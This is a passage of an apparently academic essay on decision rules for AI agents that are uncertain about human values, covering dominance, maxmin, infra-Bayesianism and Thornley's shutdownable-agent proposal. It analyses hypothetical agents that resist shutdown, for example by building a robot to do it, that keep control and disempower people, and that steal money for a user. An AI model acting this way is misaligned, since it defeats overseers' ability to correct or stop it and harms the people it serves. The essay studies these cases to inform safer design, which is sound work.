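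The KL penalty can distort the result. If the starting model is equally likely to give X, Y or Z, the penalty is β · ln 2 (about 0.69β) larger for always giving Z than for the toss between X and Y. The practitioner can remove this difference by replacing Z with a toss between two rewordings of it, each with the same scores as Z and the same starting probability as X and Y.

Training on a small example would show whether the system behaves as its objective implies. Suppose the model can give only X, Y or Z, starts with equal probabilities, and uses the holiday values with β = 1. The best policy under each rule would then be:

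| Rule | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Probability of Z | Average reward on each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected worst case | 2% | 2% | 96% | 4.0 |
| Maxmin | 42% | 42% | 16% | 4.8 |

The maxmin policy scores higher on both reward models and stays closer to the starting model, so the first policy violates unanimity even with the penalty included. The maxmin policy shows the other conflict, because the same rule would give Z about 98% of the time if the model could give only Z or one of the extremes, but it mostly gives an extreme when both are available.

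For a full-sized language model, the practitioner can compare a policy trained on the lowest score with one trained on the mean, checking whether the second has a higher average reward on every reward model without having moved further from the starting model. If it does, the practitioner should also compare the two on the first policy's training objective. If the first policy scores higher there, the rule itself favors the policy that every reward model ranks lower. If the first policy scores lower, the training failed to find the better policy.

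## Whether a value-learning agent may violate dominance

A practitioner who finds that a trained system violates dominance must decide whether that is a fault. An assistant that prefers the lakeside town (4, 4) to both the mountains (10, 0) and the city (0, 10) must violate either unanimity or outcome dominance if it can also choose a coin toss between the mountains and the city. How serious the violation is depends on which condition the assistant violates and why it has several candidate utility functions.

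### Which violation costs more

Suppose one of the candidates is correct. If an option has higher expected utility than another on every candidate, it also has higher expected utility on the correct one. An assistant that books the town instead of taking the toss therefore gives up 1 unit of expected utility by the client's true values, whichever candidate describes them.

Violating outcome dominance has no such drawback. An assistant that takes the toss will end up with a trip it ranks below the town, but that ranking comes from its own caution. A mountain person prefers the mountains to the town, and a city person prefers the city. Measured by the client's true values, taking the toss raises the expected result from 4 to 5. So if the assistant merely doesn't know which function is correct, and the correct one is in its set, violating unanimity is worse than violating outcome dominance.

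One objection is that the assistant will want to undo the result of the toss. Suppose it uses maxmin, takes the toss and gets the mountains. A trader then offers the lakeside town for a fee worth 1 on both candidates. The assistant accepts, because the lowest value rises from 0 to 3. It would do the same if it got the city. Either way it ends up with 3 on each candidate, when it could have booked the town at the start for 4. An agent that reapplies maxmin after each event can therefore violate outcome dominance and then also end up worse off on every candidate. It can prevent this by committing to keep whatever the toss gives it.

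An agent that uses expected worst case doesn't change its mind in this way, but a trader can exploit it in a single exchange, because it would give up the toss for a trip worth 0.1 under both candidate utility functions.

Another objection is that the toss may bring a disaster. Suppose a city person would get altitude sickness, so the mountains are worth −100 on candidate 2. The toss is then worth 5 on candidate 1 and −45 on candidate 2, and unanimity no longer favours it. If the city were worth 110 on candidate 2, the toss would again be worth 5 on both candidates, and unanimity would favour it. Someone who still refuses the toss must think that −100 understates the sickness, or that an even chance of 110 doesn't make up for it. Both are judgements about what is good for a city person, so they belong in candidate 2. Once candidate 2 includes them, unanimity stops favouring the toss, and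 the assistant can avoid the disaster without violating the condition.

The objection that the set may omit the correct function is harder to answer. The argument for unanimity still holds if the correct function is a weighted average of the two candidates, since every such average also ranks the toss above the town. It fails if the correct function gives the mountains 3, the city 3 and the town 4. But an omitted function could just as well describe a client who hates lakes, so the possibility of an omission doesn't by itself support choosing the town.

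To favour caution, the assistant needs a reason to expect errors in a particular direction. *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning*, an online discussion thread, suggests two. An agent that searches many options for a high score tends to find ones whose scores are too high (the optimizer's curse). People have also arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an unfamiliar change has more room to make things worse than better. Suppose the assistant estimates that its 10s should be 7s. The toss is then worth 3.5 on each candidate, and unanimity favours the town. An agent that can estimate its errors should therefore correct the candidates and keep unanimity. The case for violating unanimity is stronger when nobody can estimate the errors.

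### When no candidate is correct

If the client's values are indeterminate, the assistant can't appeal to the correct function. It can say only that the toss is better on every way of making those values precise. A defender of Negative Dominance will find this insufficient if the client can't rank the town against either of the other trips. Tarsney and colleagues explain why. Suppose an agent knows how good every outcome is, and no possible outcome of one lottery is preferable to any possible outcome of another. Then no reason for choosing the first lottery seems to defeat the agent's reasons for choosing the second, so the agent can't be required to choose the first.

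They also offer a weaker principle for people who understand incomparability as indeterminacy. One lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The toss passes this test against the town. The mountains beat the town on candidate 1, the city beats it on candidate 2, and on any weighted average of the two candidates at least one of those trips is worth 5 or more. The toss could therefore bring something better than the town on every completion, though which trip that is depends on the completion.

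This weaker principle seems to keep most of Negative Dominance's appeal, and it lets the client follow unanimity. Someone who insists on the original principle can adopt Lederman's theory and give up independence. The client may then decline the toss, which violates unanimity.

A client might also say, after careful thought, that they prefer the town to both other trips. No weighted average of the candidates gives that ranking, so the statement is evidence that the set of candidates is wrong. The assistant should add a function that fits, such as one that assigns 3 to the mountains, 3 to the city and 4 to the town. The candidates then no longer all favour the toss. The client's settled taste for compromise is one of their values, unlike the assistant's caution, which is a response to not knowing those values.

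### Fairness to people and to hypotheses

Tossing a coin can be worthwhile for its own sake when the candidates belong to different people. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, imagine a hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin instead of giving the kidney directly to one of them. But the outcome is equally good whichever patient the coin selects, so the weak version of statewise dominance counts the toss and the direct gift as equally good. Peter Diamond used an example of this kind against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, in a 1967 comment on *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*.

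An assistant that books one trip for two clients can use the same reasoning. It may rank the toss above the town, and the town above sending both clients to the mountains or the city without a toss. This ranking violates outcome dominance, but there is a good reason for it, since the toss, unlike a direct booking, gives each client an equal chance.

A common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson trace to John Broome, is that the assistant has described the outcomes badly. Going to the mountains after a fair toss differs from going there because the assistant chose them. The assistant can prefer the town to the second outcome but not to the first without violating dominance. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. For an AI system, the reply also has a practical drawback,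 because the designers must include the fairness of the procedure in what the system scores.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat chances as goods in their own right. Half a chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If so, a planner who adds up the value of each patient's prospects will favour the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory can explain this preference only with special assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to the patients', while a theory that gives chances their own value explains it more naturally.

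Diamond's argument doesn't show that the toss is better than the town. It compares a toss with giving the prize to one person outright, whereas the town gives both clients 4. Tarsney and colleagues note that people benefit only from how their lives do turn out, not from how they might have. A client who loses the toss gets a worthless week, and an earlier expectation of 5 doesn't improve it. So with two clients, the assistant has a respectable case for booking the town, which violates unanimity, and another for taking the toss, which violates outcome dominance.

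Either case can be outweighed. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. If the toss were worth 50 to each client instead of 5, it would be much harder to justify choosing the town by its equal results.

None of this carries over easily to rival hypotheses about one client. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, on Broome's account, fairness concerns people's claims to a good and requires equal treatment of equal claims, but a hypothesis has no claims. If the client is a mountain person, there is no city person who has missed a trip. If the assistant thinks candidate 1 is 60% likely, the mountains are worth 6 to the client on average and a coin toss is worth 5. Tossing the coin therefore gives the client 1 less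 on average, for the sake of a function that may describe nobody. Even if the candidates are equally likely, the toss is only as good as booking either trip directly.

The argument does apply to an assistant's policy for many clients. Suppose 60% of them are mountain people, and the assistant can't tell which. Always booking the mountains gives an average of 6 but leaves every city person with nothing. Tossing a coin for each client lowers the average to 5 but gives everyone an even chance of the right trip. Here the city people who lose under the first policy are real and have claims, so accepting the lower average benefits someone. An AI system that serves millions of people is usually in this position, even though each conversation involves only one of them.

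### Infra-Bayesian caution about values

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* traces it to the research agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the agent keeps a set of probability distributions and maximises its lowest expected utility over the set, as if an adversary were choosing the distribution. Users of the theory call this adversary Murphy. A set can be right about some things and leave the rest open. For example, it might contain every weather pattern in which weekends are dry, whatever happens on weekdays.

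One question in the discussion thread on value learning is whether the agent could treat human values as another unknown feature of its environment. Murphy would then choose the least favourable utility function as well as the least favourable facts. Whether Murphy may make one choice depend on the other determines which dominance condition the agent violates.

| What the set allows | Lowest value of the toss | Lowest value of the town | Choice | Condition violated |
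|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's tastes are independent of the coin | 5 | 4 | Toss | Outcome dominance |
| The client's tastes may depend on the coin | 0 | 4 | Town | Unanimity |

In the second row, the set includes a world in which the client loves cities whenever the coin lands heads and mountains whenever it lands tails. A designer can rule this out for a coin, but it is harder to rule out for an event such as a week of rain, which might change what the client wants. So an agent that makes very few assumptions may violate unanimity even though it uses maxmin.

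The thread also raises the worry that such an agent would see no point in learning about human values. If Murphy always picks the worst case, better information might seem to lower the highest possible utility without changing the lowest. As with the photographs on the client's wall, the worry is justified if the agent reapplies the rule after each signal, but not if it commits to a policy beforehand.

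A reply in the thread points out a problem for human overseers, which is that the utility function that makes an agent behave well depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the agent takes worst cases along the way, the right function may look strange to people. Suppose overseers want an agent that uses expected worst case to choose the toss over the town. They could raise the mountains from 0 to 5 on candidate 2 and the city from 0 to 5 on candidate 1. The agent would then choose the toss, but its record of a city person would describe someone who quite enjoys the mountains. A person who checked that record against a real city person would want to correct it, and the correction would bring back the unwanted choice.

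Overseers can also misjudge an agent that violates outcome dominance. If they test a maxmin system only on sure outcomes, they will see it choose the town over both the mountains and the city. They may conclude that it avoids extremes, and then be surprised when it prefers a lottery between the mountains and the city to the town. An agent that violates unanimity by using expected worst case is easier to predict in this respect, because its choices among sure outcomes show how it will rank lotteries over them.

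Assuming that Murphy picks the worst outcome may also be too pessimistic. The person who began the thread expects chance to bring some good luck along with the bad, and so assumes that Murphy is constrained by laws they don't yet know and may never learn. Disorder can improve a bad enough situation. For example, someone who scores below 20% on a quiz with five possible answers to each question would do better on average by guessing at random. An agent that assumes the worst about everything it can't control would miss such opportunities.

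A defender can answer that a guaranteed minimum is still worth having when the hypotheses may all be wrong, but this depends on how good the guarantee is. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees its author could find for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", although the theory may be a step towards better ones. A weak guarantee is a poor reason to reject an option that is better under every candidate utility function.

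### Uncertain objectives and paralysis

Eckersley argues for uncertainty about values on different grounds. Philosophers have proved that several attractive principles about the welfare of populations can't all hold, because together they rank some populations in a circle. Any complete ranking must therefore violate at least one of them. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to choose which one a high-stakes system should violate when people disagree so much, and that the system should have an uncertain objective instead.

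The objective could leave some pairs of populations unranked. It must then leave at least two comparisons in the circle unranked, because if only one were missing, the others would imply it by transitivity. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one principle, so the probabilities that the individual principles are violated add up to at least 1. In a circle of four principles, at least one is therefore violated with a probability of 25% or more.

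An objective that ranks options only where all the candidates agree satisfies unanimity. When the candidates have probabilities, the result depends on the decision rule. Suppose three equally likely candidates each give 15 to a different trip and 0 to the other two, while the town is worth 4 on all of them. A system that prefers one option to another whenever it is more than 60% likely to be better will prefer the town to each trip, since the town is better on two of the three candidates. But a lottery with equal chances of the three trips is worth 5 on every candidate, so the system prefers the lottery to the town. It satisfies unanimity but violates outcome dominance, much as maxmin does.

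The main difficulty is what the system should do when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and doing research that might settle the question. Eckersley admits that none is ideal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) discusses self-driving cars, which must select a path at every moment. For a moving car, doing nothing is one of the risky options, and no person could answer in time.

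Wang also argues that current AI agents can't tell when a choice is hard. If an agent adds up its objectives with fixed weights, it always gets an answer. If it lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives, the list can include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake scores higher on one objective. A system that asked for help whenever its list had more than one entry would interrupt people over questions anyone could answer.

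Choosing at random seems fine for some hard choices, such as between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but it seems wrong for Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. People sometimes resolve such choices by thinking about them until they form a preference. Wang doubts that AI agents could do this without the power to change their own objectives, and a designer who worries about oversight has good reason not to give them that power.

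Eckersley's strongest practical claim is that uncertainty makes powerful agents safer. Eckersley conjectures that agents certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others who might interfere, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of objectives. But money and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. An agent unsure whether to pursue mountains or cities can still do better on both candidates by keeping control, and unanimity then requires it to do so. Uncertainty protects people only if some candidate gives enough weight to human control. If designers left that candidate out, satisfying unanimity makes the agent more dangerous.

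### Incomplete preferences that permit shutdown

This danger gives designers a reason to build an agent that sometimes acts against all its candidate utility functions. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if its other goals are badly wrong. Designers would train the agent to have preferences between futures in which it is shut down at the same time, but not between futures in which it is shut down at different times. However much better the future with the later shutdown became, the agent would still not prefer it. Here, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and it chooses at random when it has no preference.

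An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be alarming. Thornley replies that each action only changes the probabilities of shutdown at different times, and that an agent with no preference among several results shouldn't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who likes five ice-cream flavours equally won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel that picks one.

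From this Thornley derives a rule called Neutrality. It compares two actions separately for each time at which shutdown might occur. If one action is at least as good for every such time, and better for some, the agent chooses it. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips:

| Action | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
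| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because whether shutdown comes early or late, the agent makes one more paperclip by not resisting. Neutrality also answers much of Wentworth's worry that an agent with incomplete preferences might settle on a plan to stop its operators from shutting it down. Such a plan nearly always takes resources, and a neutral agent won't use them just to change when it is shut down.

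The design makes the agent reckless. Suppose an agent earns money for a user. It can work for $1, with a 99% chance of staying in operation and earning another $100, or steal $2, with a 1% chance of staying in operation and earning the same $100. Working brings $100 on average and stealing brings $3. But the agent steals, because stealing brings a dollar more for any given shutdown time. If every candidate for the user's values ranks working higher, the design makes the agent violate unanimity.

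Thornley's fuller version of the rule, which lets the agent make long-term investments, can violate unanimity even when the agent has no influence over shutdown. It adds up the expected utilities for the different shutdown times without weighting them by how likely each time is. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of surviving its first step. One action brings $3 only if the agent doesn't survive that step, and another brings $2 only if it does. With equal scales, the agent compares 3 with 2 and takes the first action, even though that action is worth 3 cents on average and the second is worth $1.98. Designers can rescale the utilities to match the shutdown probabilities they expect, but a fixed scale won't fit every situation.

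Thornley assumes the agent's own preferences satisfy Negative Dominance and uses this principle to extend the agent's lack of preference from futures to lotteries. The agent violates independence, as Lederman's theorem suggests it would. Thornley thinks the agent can still avoid money pumps by making a plan and keeping to it.

Neutrality also fails to rule out some resistance to shutdown. Suppose the agent has already earned $2 and will soon see a coin toss. On heads it will earn nothing more and be shut down late. On tails it will probably be shut down early, but it would earn another $3 if it survived. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. The robot makes survival after tails more likely, which raises the agent's average earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33. If the robot is free, a neutral agent builds it. If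 the robot costs $1, the average is $2.33, less than without the robot, so the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly in practice, and expects an agent that does make one to choose the cheapest method, which people will probably notice.

Thornley proposes to correct recklessness by retraining the agent. People can shut it down and teach it to count theft as a loss, so that working is better than stealing whatever the shutdown time. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple reinforcement learning agents to choose as the proposal requires, but this is weak evidence about the behavior of much larger systems.

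Retraining also works only if the harm done before shutdown is tolerable. People can't reverse a release of dangerous chemicals the way they can return $2, and the prospect of an early shutdown won't deter a neutral agent from causing one. The case for giving up unanimity in this way is therefore strongest where people can repair an agent's mistakes and distrust its candidate set more than they fear those mistakes.
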